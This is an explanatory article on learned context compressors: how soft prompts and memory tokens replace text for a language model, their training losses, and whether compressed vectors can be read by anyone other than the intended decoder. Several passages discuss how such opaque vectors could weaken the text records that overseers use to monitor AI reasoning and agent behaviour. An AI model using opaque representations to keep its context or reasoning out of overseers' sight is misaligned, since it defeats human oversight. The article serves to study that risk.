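# Learned context compressors and whether anyone but their decoder can read them

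## How a language model can read vectors in place of words

A learned context compressor is a neural network that turns a long text into a short series of vectors, which a language model then takes as input in place of the text. A vector is an ordered list of numbers, here usually several thousand. Engineers build compressors because a language model costs more to run the longer its input is. They train the compressors so that the model still gives good answers when it reads the vectors. The training does not require the vectors to mean anything to a person or to any other model, and whether they do is partly testable.

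### Tokens, embeddings and the attention cache

Before text reaches a language model, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and gives each token its number in a fixed list called the vocabulary. Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google DeepMind, has a vocabulary of 262,000 entries, according to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025).

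The model first replaces each token with a row of numbers, called the token's embedding. It looks these rows up in an embedding table, which has one row for every entry in the vocabulary. In the largest Gemma 3 model, this table holds 1.4 billion of the 27 billion parameters (the numbers that training sets), or about 5,400 per token. A token gets the same row wherever it occurs, so "spring" starts with the same embedding in a sentence about water as in one about the weather.

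Everything after the lookup is arithmetic on vectors. The text is now a matrix with one row per token, and it passes through a stack of layers that each update every row. These intermediate values are called activations. The vectors for the two "springs" have become different by the upper layers, because each layer mixes in information from neighbouring positions.

The mixing happens through attention. Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025), in *Cartridges*, give the standard form. At each layer, the model computes three further vectors from each row: a query q, a key k and a value v. The output at position i is a weighted average of the values at that position and all earlier ones:

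yᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ, where aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₜ exp(qᵢ·kₜ / √d)

Both sums run over positions up to i, and d is the length of the vectors. A position whose key points in the same direction as the current query gets a large weight. After the last layer, the model converts the final row into a probability for each entry in the vocabulary, picks a token, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process.

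Because no position uses information from later ones, the keys and values of text that the model has already processed never change. The model therefore stores them in an attention cache, which most papers call the KV cache, instead of recomputing them. In the standard design, the cache holds a key and a value for every token at every layer. When a model answers a question about a document, it works from this cache rather than from the words, which it converted to vectors at the first step.

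### Inputs that match no word

The lookup limits ordinary input to 262,000 points in a space of about 5,400 dimensions. The later layers don't enforce that limit. They apply the same arithmetic to any vector with the right number of dimensions, whether or not it is one of those points. A random vector would presumably produce nothing useful. But the output varies smoothly with the input numbers, so a computer can calculate how a small change to each number would reduce the model's error, make that change, and repeat until the vector is useful.

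In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) put a series of trainable vectors, typically 100, in front of the embedded text. They trained only those vectors and left the language model frozen, meaning its weights did not change. The trained series is called a soft prompt, and its vectors need not match any words. On SuperGLUE, a set of eight English comprehension tasks, soft prompts for a model of 11 billion parameters did as well as retraining the entire model. A five-vector prompt for that model contains only 20,480 numbers.

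Lester and colleagues also checked which words lay nearest to the trained vectors. When they initialized a vector with the embedding of an answer label, that label usually remained its nearest neighbour after training. They could not otherwise interpret the prompts. So vectors can steer a model very effectively even when people can barely interpret them.

A soft prompt of this kind encodes a task and stays the same for every input, but vectors can also carry the content of one particular input. In *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models*, Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues (2021) froze a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned only from text and trained a separate network to turn each picture into two vectors of the same length as a word embedding. The frozen model answered 29.5% of questions about pictures correctly, and 38.2% after four worked examples. A control version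 trained with blacked-out pictures reached 26.2% and 33.3%. The modest gain over the control, three to five percentage points, came from vectors that were not produced from text. Retraining the language model along with the picture network made the results worse.

Mixed input of this sort is now common. Gemma 3 receives each image as 256 vectors, which its makers call soft tokens. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes image vectors that sit among the word vectors and go through the same layers. That model was trained on images from the start, so it isn't evidence of what a text-only model can take in.

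### What a long context costs

A model's context is everything in its input, including instructions, documents, the conversation so far and the output of any tools. Longer contexts require more computation and more memory. Every token attends to all the tokens before it, so the number of query-key pairs grows with the square of the length, which *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) calls prohibitive for very long inputs. The key-value cache grows only in proportion to the length, but it takes up scarce memory on the processor. For the largest Gemma 3 model, a context of about 32,000 tokens adds 18.7 gigabytes to the 54 gigabytes of weights. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that the peak output of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, running on a single Nvidia H100 chip, fell by a factor of 77 when the context grew from 1,000 tokens to 120,000.

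Better model design has eased some of this pressure. DeepSeek's V4 models handle a million tokens, and at that length the larger one needs a tenth of its predecessor's cache. V4.1-Flash cuts the main part of the cache to 890 bytes per token, 437 times less than DeepSeek's first model, so a million tokens fit in under a gigabyte. Part of the saving comes from merging the cache entries of neighbouring tokens, which is a kind of compression inside the model. The model still takes words as input, though, so anyone who keeps the input has the full text.

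There are reasons to shorten a context even when storing it takes less memory. In *From Long Context to Selective Memory*, Gou (2026) points out that long inputs bury important evidence among repeated and outdated material, and that models use information unevenly depending on its position. Assistants that run for days also accumulate more history than anyone wants to reprocess.

### Dropping words or replacing them

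Hard compression shortens a text but keeps it as text, so the output still consists of tokens from the vocabulary. *Prompt Compression for Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates two kinds with a short passage about the solar system and a question about which planet is the largest. A filtering method deletes the low-information words and leaves fragments such as "Earth third closest planet Sun". A paraphrasing method rewrites the passage as two brief sentences, one on Earth and one on Jupiter. LLMLingua, a well-known filter, removes the tokens that a small language model can predict most easily, which shortens some prompts twentyfold.

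People can more or less read the shortened text because it is still made of words, though readability is not a design goal. *Fundamental Limits of Prompt Compression* (2024) notes that the text has to make sense only to the target model. Gou adds that heavily pruned text can be ungrammatical and detached from its source, so readers can't always trace it back.

Soft compression replaces the words with vectors. In the solar system example, a handful of special tokens replace the passage, and nothing about Jupiter is visible in them. A trained module, the compressor, produces the vectors, and a language model, the decoder, receives them and writes the answer. *FlexComp* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement. The compressor E turns a context c into K vectors, m = E(c; K), and a frozen decoder D produces the answer from those vectors and a question q, as D(m, q). Each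 vector is a memory token. The compression ratio is the number of original tokens divided by the number of memory tokens.

Suppose a compressor turns a 1,000-token contract into 50 vectors, a ratio of 20. A user asks a 20-token question, and the decoder looks those tokens up in its embedding table as always. Its input is then 70 vectors, 50 of which match no word. The contract now takes up 50 places in the attention cache instead of 1,000. By the formula in *Large Language Model as Token Compressor and Decompressor* (2026), the computation for attention among the contract's own positions falls by the square of the ratio, a factor of 400. The computation for attention from the question to the contract falls only by a factor of 20, and the compressor still has to process all 1,000 tokens once. Compression therefore saves the most computation when many questions use the same vectors.

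The ratio measures positions, not storage. Identifying a token from a vocabulary of 262,000 entries takes 18 bits, so the contract as a list of token numbers fits in a little over 2 kilobytes. Fifty vectors of 5,400 numbers, at two bytes per number, take up 540 kilobytes. The "compressed" contract therefore needs about 240 times as much disk space as the original, and the saving appears only when the decoder runs. In the most extreme setting that Zhao and colleagues tested, one vector of 2,048 numbers stands for 510 tokens. Even that vector has room for about 4 kilobytes, while the token numbers need little more than 1, so a lack of raw space does not explain any loss of detail.

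Memory tokens can enter a decoder at two points. In LatentPress (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), they enter where word embeddings would and pass through all the layers. Other systems skip the input stage and write keys and values straight into the attention cache. Eyuboglu and colleagues train such a cache separately for each collection of documents, with the model frozen. Some earlier designs, including gist tokens (special tokens whose activations stand in for a longer prompt), change the decoder's weights, so the original model cannot use the vectors.

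Engineers who give up readable text mainly gain higher compression ratios at a given quality. When Eyuboglu and colleagues tried existing methods for shortening prompts and trimming caches on demanding long-document tasks, quality dropped quickly beyond a ratio of 2. Their trained caches matched the quality of the full text with 38.6 times less memory, but each document collection required a separate training run.

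Much of LatentPress's success came from leaving the user's words uncompressed. It kept everything the user said as ordinary word embeddings and compressed only the assistant's replies into vectors. On 500 questions about past conversations, a frozen decoder scored 0.504 with the conversations compressed 7.7 times, 0.490 with the full text and 0.184 with a written summary, though the summaries were shorter, at a compression ratio of 12. When Xu and colleagues compressed both sides of the conversation at one rate, accuracy fell to between 0.06 and 0.12.

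### The text that overseers rely on

People who check what AI systems know, intend or do work largely from text. They read prompts, logs of what agents did, and the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Models write this reasoning mainly because it improves their answers, but *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) observes that a second model can also inspect it and flag what looks wrong. Investigators also need readable records to establish afterwards how agents behaved and reasoned. For example, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises a report on how some 1,200 OpenAI agents did so during one week of July 2026.

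A model's written reasoning is already an imperfect guide to its computation. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) describes limits at each step from a model's internal computation to its written reasoning, and from there to an outside monitor. Outsiders also cannot always see the reasoning. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Anthropic's interface can return the raw reasoning, a summary or neither, and OpenAI's reasoning models expose only summaries. For long sessions, OpenAI also offers a feature that condenses earlier context into an encrypted item, which its guide describes as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". Encryption would make plain text unreadable too, so the feature is not evidence that vectors have replaced words there.

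Xu and colleagues say explicitly that a model's stored context need not be readable by people, and this is hard to fault as engineering. But it changes the record available to an overseer. A log that used to hold a contract, or a month of an assistant's notes, might instead hold 50 vectors, and the decoder would still answer questions from them as before. How this affects everyone else depends on who, apart from that decoder, can recover the contents.

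## How compressors are trained to serve a decoder

A compressor's code comes from training, not from design by hand. Engineers choose a loss, a number that measures how badly the decoder did on a training example, and a computer adjusts the compressor's weights to lower it. The decoder can stay frozen, as with soft prompts, but training changes the compressor's weights instead of adjusting the vectors directly. The compressor thus learns to produce whatever vectors that decoder can use.

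### Three losses

In the earlier example of the 1,000-token contract, c stands for the contract's tokens and m for the 50 memory tokens that replace them. All three common losses depend on p, the probability the decoder assigns to each next token. During training, the decoder always receives the correct preceding tokens, even if it would have generated different ones.

The reconstruction loss measures how well the decoder can write out the contract from the memory tokens:

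L_rec = −Σₜ log p(cₜ | m, c₁…cₜ₋₁)

Each term is zero if the decoder gives the correct token a probability of 1, and grows as that probability falls. The sum covers the whole contract, so a token of boilerplate counts as much as a token of the termination date. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) object in *Autoencoding-Free Context Compression for LLMs via Contextual Semantic Anchors* that users rarely want the text back and usually want an answer. However, tokens that the decoder could guess from the preceding words add little to the loss, so the memory tokens mainly have to carry what the decoder could not guess.

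The continuation loss has the same form, but the target is the text o that comes after the compressed part:

L_cont = −Σₜ log p(oₜ | m, o₁…oₜ₋₁)

Training a compressor to predict later text rewards keeping whatever helps with that prediction, such as the subject, the parties' names and the defined terms. It doesn't reward keeping a clause that nothing later refers to. If engineers have questions with reference answers, they can put a question after the memory tokens and use the answer as the target, which trains the compressor to keep the kind of information people ask about.

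The distillation loss has no reference text at all. The decoder runs twice on a question q, once with the full contract (the teacher) and once with the memory tokens (the student), and the loss measures how far apart the two sets of predictions are:

L_KL = Σₜ KL( p(· | c, q, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ‖ p(· | m, q, y₁…yₜ₋₁) )

Here y is the answer, and KL(P‖Q) = Σᵥ P(v) log(P(v)/Q(v)), where v ranges over the vocabulary. This Kullback-Leibler divergence is zero only when the two distributions agree. Minimising it trains the compressor to produce vectors that make the decoder behave as it would with the contract in its context, including how it ranks the words it doesn't choose. It also trains the compressor to reproduce the teacher's mistakes. Guo, Zhang and Ren (2026), in *Compression Beyond the Uncompressed*, give an example in which the retrieved documents contained the right answer, the full-context model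 got it wrong, and the compressed model reproduced the error. They therefore distil only on questions that the teacher answers correctly.

### Retraining the model along with its compressor

In gisting, one network is both compressor and decoder. Mu, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens*, wanted to shorten instructions such as a request to translate a sentence into French. They added a new gist token to the model's vocabulary and put up to ten copies of it between the instruction and the sentence. They then changed the attention mask, which controls which positions can attend to which, so that positions after the gist tokens could attend to those tokens but not to the instruction. For these later positions, the mask sets the weights aᵢⱼ on the instruction to zero. The model could therefore translate the sentence only if the keys and values at the gist positions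 held the instruction. After training, an engineer can store those keys and values and drop the instruction.

Gisting needs no special compression loss, and its mask took roughly ten lines of code. Mu and colleagues fine-tuned the model with the usual next-token loss on about 130,000 examples whose answers came from versions of GPT-3. Because GPT-3 produced those answers from the full instructions, they describe the procedure as an approximate form of distillation.

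ChatGPT then compared the outputs with those of a model that had the same training but could attend to the whole instruction. A win rate of 50% would mean equal quality. The gist version of LLaMA-7B won 49.7% of the time on unfamiliar instructions of the kind used in training, and 45.8% on instructions written by people. One gist token did about as well as ten. Mu and colleagues also tried a readable alternative, replacing each instruction with its most distinctive keyword ("salary" for a request to draft a letter asking for a raise). It won 24.6% of the time on the human-written instructions, against 22.2% for a model that got no instruction. So the activations at one position held far more than one readable word. But the instructions were only about 20 to 26 tokens long, so the result is limited evidence about much longer texts such as contracts.

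Longer documents were the aim of Chevalier, Wettig and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting Language Models to Compress Contexts*. Their AutoCompressors process a document in segments of up to 2,048 tokens. After each segment come 50 special summary tokens, and the model's outputs at those positions become 50 summary vectors, which go in front of the next segment as a soft prompt. The vectors accumulate: the third segment follows the vectors of the first and the second, 100 in all. The loss is the continuation loss added up over the document:

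L = −(1/N) Σᵢ Σₜ log p(xᵢ,ₜ | xᵢ,₁…xᵢ,ₜ₋₁, σ₁…σᵢ₋₁)

where xᵢ,ₜ is token t of segment i, σᵢ stands for the summary vectors of segment i, and N is the number of tokens in the document. The first segment has no summary in front of it, so its share of the loss keeps the model in practice on ordinary text. Chevalier and colleagues ruled out distillation because the teacher would have had to take in the entire document, and its context window was too short. To save memory, they also stopped the backward calculation after two compression steps. Training therefore adjusts a summary only for its use in the segments soon after it, although they found that this did no harm to the predictions.

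Compressing 6,144 tokens of earlier text into 150 vectors lowered a 2.7-billion-parameter model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 6.28 to 5.93. A version given 2,048 tokens of plain text instead reached 5.94. Compression worked less well for Llama-2, where 100 vectors made from 4,096 tokens helped about as much as 512 plain tokens. Chevalier and colleagues retrained all the weights of the smaller model. For Llama-2 they used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra weights that are added to them. In both cases, the vectors suit a model that changed along with them during training.

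### Writing for a decoder that stays the same

Ge, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Autoencoder for Context Compression in a Large Language Model*, use separate models for compression and decoding. The encoder of their system, ICAE, is a copy of the decoder with LoRA weights added, which increase the parameter count by about 1%. It processes up to 512 tokens of text followed by 128 learned placeholders, and its outputs at the placeholders are the memory tokens. The decoder, an unmodified Llama model, receives these memory tokens in place of word embeddings.

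ICAE is trained in two stages. The first combines reconstruction and continuation on large amounts of general text, with a special token after the vectors to signal when the decoder should reconstruct. Ge and colleagues added continuation because they expected reconstruction alone to generalise poorly. The second stage uses 240,000 examples, each with a text, a prompt about it and a good response. Compression at a ratio of 4 was noticeably lossy. GPT-4 compared a Llama-2 chat model working from 128 vectors with the same model working from the original text, and the model using vectors won 20% of the comparisons, lost 45% and tied the rest. Zhao and colleagues point out that two later compressors, 500xCompressor and SAC, still share ICAE's interface but differ in where the vectors go and how the encoder is trained.

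*xRAG* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) skips the encoder's training altogether. Search systems already store a vector for every passage so that they can find passages whose vectors lie near a question's vector, and *xRAG* uses these stored vectors as memory tokens. It freezes both the search model and the language model and trains only a projector, a two-layer network that turns a search vector into one vector the decoder can take as input. With Mistral-7B as the decoder, the projector makes up 0.46% of the total parameters. Training starts with a kind of reconstruction, in which the decoder receives the projected vector with a request to paraphrase it and the target is the original passage. It then continues on about a million examples with questions or other tasks, using the sum of the answer loss and the distillation loss.

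Across six kinds of task, Mistral-7B averaged 36.5 without a passage, 43.6 with a passage of about 175 tokens and 42.5 with the single vector. Most of that last score evidently comes from the model's prior knowledge. In *ARC-Encoder*, Pilchen, Grave and Perez (2025) rebuilt xRAG with their own training data and tested it on SQuAD, which has questions about details of a given passage. It answered only 23.9% correctly, compared with 17.1% with no passage and 77.7% with the full text.

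Pilchen and colleagues at the Paris laboratory Kyutai built their own compressor from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. They removed its last two layers and its causal mask, so that each position can also attend to later ones. The encoder compresses the text in the attention step of the last remaining layer, where it averages the queries of neighbouring tokens in groups of four or eight but leaves the keys and values uncompressed. Each averaged query still attends to every position in the text and produces one vector per group. A small two-layer network then converts these vectors to the size of the decoder's embeddings. The number of vectors grows with the text, whereas ICAE uses the same number of slots for short and long passages.

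Pretraining on 2.6 billion tokens alternates between reconstruction and continuation. In continuation, a stretch of an otherwise uncompressed text is compressed, and the target is the text right after it. The encoder then trains on question answering, translation and summarisation examples in which the documents are compressed but the questions are not. The decoder stays frozen throughout, and one encoder can serve several decoders if each has its own small converter. At a compression ratio of 4, a Llama decoder averaged 48.0 on six benchmarks, compared with 47.4 when given the full text. A Mistral decoder averaged 46.5, compared with 49.2 for the full text.

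### How much reconstruction is useful

One might expect the best compressor to be the one from which the decoder can reproduce the text exactly. Pilchen and colleagues trained an encoder on reconstruction alone, and on passages of up to about 128 tokens the decoder could write out the text almost perfectly from a sixteenth as many vectors. But when they then gave it a task, it tended to recite the passage instead of picking out what was relevant. They measured the effect by pretraining several encoders with different shares of reconstruction batches, fine-tuning each one, and averaging the scores on the six benchmarks, at a ratio of 8:

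| Reconstruction batches in pretraining | Average score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 39.8 |
| 20% | 41.6 |
| 50% | 41.5 |
| 100% | 37.5 |

Repeated runs of Pilchen and colleagues' default set-up had a standard deviation of 0.4 points, so the results don't separate 20% from 50%, but both extremes are clearly worse. Fine-tuning on real tasks did not make up for pretraining on reconstruction alone. Early in training, mainly the reconstruction loss fell. The researchers interpret this to mean that the encoder first learns to produce vectors the decoder can process, and that continuation then makes those vectors useful. They also tried adding distillation during fine-tuning, but it took a lot of computation and didn't help.

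Other groups leave reconstruction out. In Liu and colleagues' system, SAC, the encoder uses existing tokens instead of placeholders. It marks one token in each chunk of the text as an anchor and gathers information from the whole text into that token's keys and values. SAC is pretrained only on continuation, and adding reconstruction made it perform worse. At a compression ratio of about 15, a frozen Llama model with 1 billion parameters scored 55.0 with SAC on six question-answering datasets, compared with 44.5 with ICAE's method under the same training.

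The Boa Compressor casts doubt on the simple explanation that SAC starts from real tokens, which the decoder can already use, and so doesn't need the alignment that reconstruction provides.

In *Linear-Time Context Compression with State-Space Encoding*, Serra Ortega, Barsky and colleagues (2026) trained a Mamba encoder on next-token prediction over 10 billion tokens and then on distillation, with no reconstruction at any stage. A Mamba network processes text in a single pass with a running state of fixed size, so its internal vectors are unrelated to the decoder's. A learned projection turns the encoder's outputs into keys and values for each layer of a frozen decoder. At a ratio of 16, the decoder scored 80.2 on the kinds of question used in training, against 83.7 with the full text and 13.5 with none. On unfamiliar datasets, the gap between compressed and full text was wider even at a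 ratio of 4 (63.7 against 71.6).

Reconstruction therefore helps in some recipes and can be left out of others. This matters to anyone who wants to recover the text, because reconstruction is the only one of the three losses that directly rewards doing so.

### The designs of 2026

Xu and colleagues trained the LatentPress compressor for only 1,000 steps on 400 pieces of conversation. They built it from frozen copies of the decoder's two lowest layers and a single trainable layer, which has 12.8 million parameters compared with the decoder's 7 billion. The trainable layer initially passes its input through unchanged, so the memory tokens start out close to averages of ordinary word embeddings. The loss is an equally weighted sum of reconstruction and distillation terms.

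On long documents, where there are no user turns to leave uncompressed, the compressor's training data made a large difference. A 7-billion-parameter decoder scored 43.8 with the full text. With a compressor trained on questions about past conversations, it scored 45.1, 40.7 and 32.9 at compression ratios of 4, 8 and 16. With one trained on questions from the document datasets themselves, it scored 49.1, 43.8 and 37.8.

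*Compressing Long Context into Answer-Aligned Memory Embeddings for LLM Inference* (Rahman, Amin and colleagues, 2026) focuses the training more narrowly on answers. Its framework, CMC, joins a small encoder such as GPT2-Large to a frozen decoder from another model family. The first phase trains for reconstruction of the whole text, with an extra loss term for the first half. The second phase combines an answer loss, a distillation loss whose teacher gets only a window of the text, and a contrastive loss that pulls the average of the memory tokens towards the decoder's internal vector at the answer.

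On SQuAD, CMC with a Llama decoder gave 67.0% exact matches. The decoder also receives a window of plain text, which Rahman and colleagues centred on the known position of the answer in these experiments. The window alone scored 62.4%, and CMC without the window scored 17.0%, so the vectors added less than five points to a text that already contained the answer. With first-phase training only, the score was 58.9%, lower than with no vectors. Choosing the vectors at random gave the same score, so I would not take this as support for the finding that pure reconstruction makes poor memory tokens.

 

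In early experiments for *End-to-End Context Compression at Scale*, Li, McLeish and colleagues (2026) found that fully frozen decoders did substantially worse than retrained ones. They then trained a 0.6-billion-parameter encoder together with a 4-billion-parameter decoder on nearly 400 billion tokens. Training everything at once from the start damaged the models, so they unfroze the converter between the two networks first, then the encoder, and finally the decoder. Most of the training text alternates between compressed and plain stretches, with the next-token loss applied to the plain ones. Some reconstruction tasks help preserve fine detail. The retrained decoder behaves much as it did before on ordinary text.

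This model can also compress its own reasoning as it writes. After every 512 new tokens, the encoder turns the oldest 512 that remain as text into 32 vectors, and the model continues from the vectors and its most recent words. It solved 90.5% of the problems in a standard mathematics test with this compression and 92.5% without it. The reasoning exists as text before the encoder compresses it, so a developer could keep a log.

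Guo and colleagues add a training signal that doesn't depend on imitation. After distillation, they apply reinforcement learning to the questions that the teacher got wrong. The compressed model writes several answers to each question, and those that contain the reference answer earn a reward of 1. They train both the compressor and the decoder, a Mistral model, with LoRA. At a compression ratio of 16, the resulting model scored more than two points higher on average than the same model given the full documents, although the full-document model had no tuning of this kind. Apart from a penalty for straying too far from the distilled model, this stage rewards only correct answers and doesn't measure whether the vectors record the document faithfully.

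At least one company uses trained vectors in a commercial product. According to Shopify, whose account InfoQ's *Shopify Introduces Gisting* (2026) covered in September, about 1,500 gist tokens have replaced the system prompt of about 6,000 tokens that an agent in its Sidekick assistant used to put at the start of every request. The method follows a 2022 proposal by Wingate, Shoeybi and Sorensen to train a soft prompt as a substitute for one specific text, and despite its name it does not use Mu and colleagues' mask. Shopify froze the model and trained only the 1,500 embeddings, with the distillation loss. Each embedding started as the average of four consecutive prompt tokens, which made the initial loss seven times smaller than a random start did. At 350 requests a minute, the median response time fell from 6.8 to 4.2 seconds, and Shopify needed 14% fewer processors for this traffic.

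Shopify's system does not strictly have a compressor, since nothing in it could shorten a second prompt. It also poses little difficulty for an overseer, who can ask Shopify for the original 6,000 tokens. But Shopify also describes later training the model's weights and the gist embeddings together on new data. The written prompt is then only the embeddings' starting point, and whatever this training adds to them may not be written down anywhere.

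The designs differ most in what they do to the decoder:

| Method | Work | Decoder | Training signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gisting | Mu and colleagues | Retrained | Answers, with a mask |
| AutoCompressors | Chevalier and colleagues | Retrained, in part through LoRA | Continuation |
| ICAE | Ge and colleagues | Frozen | Reconstruction, continuation, answers |
| xRAG | Cheng and colleagues | Frozen | Reconstruction, answers, distillation |
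| ARC-Encoder | Pilchen and colleagues | Frozen | Reconstruction, continuation, answers |
| SAC | Liu and colleagues | Frozen | Continuation, answers |
| Boa | Serra Ortega and colleagues | Frozen | Continuation, distillation |
| LatentPress | Xu and colleagues | Frozen | Reconstruction, distillation |
| CMC | Rahman and colleagues | Frozen | Reconstruction, answers, distillation, contrast |
| Latent Context Language Models | Li and colleagues | Retrained in the later stages | Continuation, reconstruction, answers |
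| DEX-Comp | Guo and colleagues | Retrained through LoRA | Distillation, correct answers |
| Production gist tokens | Shopify | Frozen at first | Distillation |

### No term for a human reader

None of these training signals involves a person or any other reader except the decoder. In the formulas for reconstruction, continuation and distillation, the memory tokens m appear only as input to the decoder's predictions. Two sets of vectors that lead the decoder to the same predictions therefore have the same loss, even if one consists of recognisable word embeddings and the other resembles nothing in the vocabulary. CMC's contrastive term applies to the vectors themselves, but it compares them with the decoder's internal state.

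Training neither rewards nor penalizes readability. Some design choices even keep the vectors close to familiar representations. LatentPress and Shopify start from averages of word embeddings, and Liu and colleagues found that SAC's vectors resemble the decoder's own keys and values for the original text more closely than those of earlier methods. The researchers made these choices to speed up training or raise scores, so any gain in readability would be a by-product.

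People who build compressors acknowledge that the vectors may not be readable. Guo and colleagues count it as an advantage that the vectors need not correspond to readable tokens, because this keeps the representation flexible. A survey, *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026), describes moving from shortened text to vectors as trading interpretability and portability for a higher compression ratio. Xu and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation of LatentPress that its memory tokens are harder to interpret and debug than text.

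An engineer who wanted readable vectors could add a term to the loss, such as a penalty on distance from the nearest word embeddings. This would probably reduce accuracy somewhat, and none of the twelve systems in the table has such a term. The closest is the reconstruction loss, which rewards vectors from which the decoder can reproduce the text, and so also helps anyone else who can run that decoder. But SAC and Boa score well without a reconstruction loss. How much of a contract an outsider could recover from 50 vectors may therefore depend as much on how the compressor was trained as on the compression ratio.

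## What it means for information to be usable by one decoder and not another

An overseer who has the 50 vectors but not the contract might call them unreadable. The word can describe at least four situations, and the overseer's options differ in each.

### Four senses of "unreadable"

Vectors may be unreadable to others because someone encrypted them. A good cipher hides a text from everyone without the key, even an attacker who has millions of texts paired with their encrypted versions. OpenAI's encrypted record of earlier context is unreadable in this sense, whatever form its contents take. An ordinary compressor offers no such protection, since nobody designed its vectors to be hard to read and no mathematical result suggests that they are.

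The vectors might be readable only with a particular model's weights. Anyone who can run that model as the decoder can use it to answer questions about the contract. For Llama and other open models, anyone can download the weights. But if engineers retrained the decoder along with the compressor, as in gisting, outsiders need the retrained version, which the company may never release.

Training a translator might also be enough. An outsider who can run the compressor can compress any number of texts, collect the vectors, and train a network to turn such vectors into words or into input for another model. This fails against a good cipher. In public-key encryption, for example, anyone can encrypt as many texts as they like, but the resulting pairs don't help them decrypt anything else. Whether a translator works on memory tokens has to be tested by experiment.

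Finally, the content might not fit into words at any reasonable length. Kolmogorov complexity is one way to make this precise. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object. The conditional version, K(x|y), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x given y as input. If the shortest description of some vectors ran to a thousand pages, no translator could make them readable in practice.

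The contract and the compressor together determine the 50 vectors exactly, so K(vectors | compressor), the length of the shortest program that produces the vectors given the compressor, is at most slightly more than the length of the contract. Vectors with no source text, such as a trained soft prompt, Shopify's embeddings after further training, or the vectors for a photograph, are therefore more likely to have no short program. Even a short program may not be an explanation that a person could follow.

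Vectors that only the decoder can use today may become usable by others once somebody trains a translator, so a useful definition of readability has to specify the reader.

### Shannon information assumes an ideal reader

Claude Shannon's information theory measures uncertainty in bits. Let Y be a fact about the contract, such as whether it allows early termination. The entropy of Y is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

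where the sum runs over the possible answers. It is 1 bit for a yes/no question whose answers are equally likely. The mutual information between the memory tokens m and the fact is the drop in entropy when m is known:

I(m; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | m)

The second term describes a reader with unlimited computing power who knows exactly how vectors and facts are related. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), a different team from the one behind LatentPress, illustrate a consequence of this with the RSA cipher. Given the public key, a text and its encrypted version determine each other, so they have the same mutual information with anything one might want to predict, even though only the unencrypted text is useful in practice.

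*Why Finite Intelligence Works in an Infinite World* (2026) gives a cleaner version, using a random string X of n bits and a one-way permutation f, which maps each n-bit string to a unique n-bit string and is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Both X and f(X) carry n bits of information about X. A reader is then asked whether X has an even or odd number of ones at some randomly chosen positions. Anyone with X can count them. If one-way permutations exist, a reader with only f(X) and a feasible amount of computation can do at most negligibly better than guessing.

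### Usable information names the reader

Xu and colleagues replace the ideal reader with a family V of permitted readers. A member f of the family takes the vectors and returns a probability for each possible answer. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average surprise that any member achieves:

H_V(Y | m) = inf over f in V of E[ −log₂ f[m](Y) ]

Here E is the average over many contracts, and inf means the lowest value that members of V can reach or approach. H_V(Y | ∅) is the same quantity for readers who receive nothing. The usable information, which Xu and colleagues call predictive V-information, is the difference:

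I_V(m → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | m)

If the family V contains every possible function, V-information equals Shannon's mutual information. If V contains only the functions a certain model can compute, it measures how much the vectors help that model predict the answer. A larger family never predicts worse than a smaller one inside it, but the vectors don't always help it more, because it may also predict better without them.

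The definition requires optional ignorance, which means that a reader must be able to ignore the vectors and give the answer it would have given without them. This guarantees that usable information is never negative. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, note that people and neural networks without frozen weights easily meet this condition. A single frozen decoder may not, because a misleading input can make its answers worse than no input would. The measure can therefore be negative for a frozen decoder unless it is given the option of discarding the vectors.

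The formula refers to the best reader in the family, which training may not find. Frey and Ethayarajh point out that nothing guarantees it will for large language models. A poor score on new contracts may therefore only mean that the training went badly, though a good score is still evidence that the information is usable.

Frey and Ethayarajh also use the measure to compare machines with people. They studied more than six million Etsy product listings and found that, after the release of ChatGPT, listings contained 0.143 bits more machine-usable information about whether an AI agent would select the product. A study with human readers found little or no change in how much information people could use. So even ordinary text can become more informative for one kind of reader and not for another.

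### Why an adapter can help without adding anything

A theorem called the data processing inequality states that computing on a message cannot increase its Shannon information about anything else. For any function t,

I(t(m); Y) ≤ I(m; Y)

Processing a message can increase its usable information, even though it cannot add Shannon information. Xu and colleagues observe that decrypting a message raises the usable information for an ordinary language-processing program from almost zero, because decryption does computation that the program could not do itself.

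Some invented numbers show what this means for memory tokens. Suppose half of all contracts allow early termination, so a reader who knows nothing else has 1 bit of uncertainty about whether a given contract does. The intended decoder receives the vectors and always gives the true answer a probability of 0.95. Its remaining uncertainty is −log₂ 0.95, or 0.07 bits, so 0.93 bits were usable. A second model receives the same vectors but cannot interpret them, and gives each answer a probability of 0.5. After someone trains an adapter to convert the vectors for it, the second model gives the true answer a probability of 0.8.

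| Reader (invented figures) | Probability of the true answer | Remaining uncertainty | Usable information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended decoder | 0.95 | 0.07 bits | 0.93 bits |
| Second model | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Second model with adapter | 0.8 | 0.32 bits | 0.68 bits |

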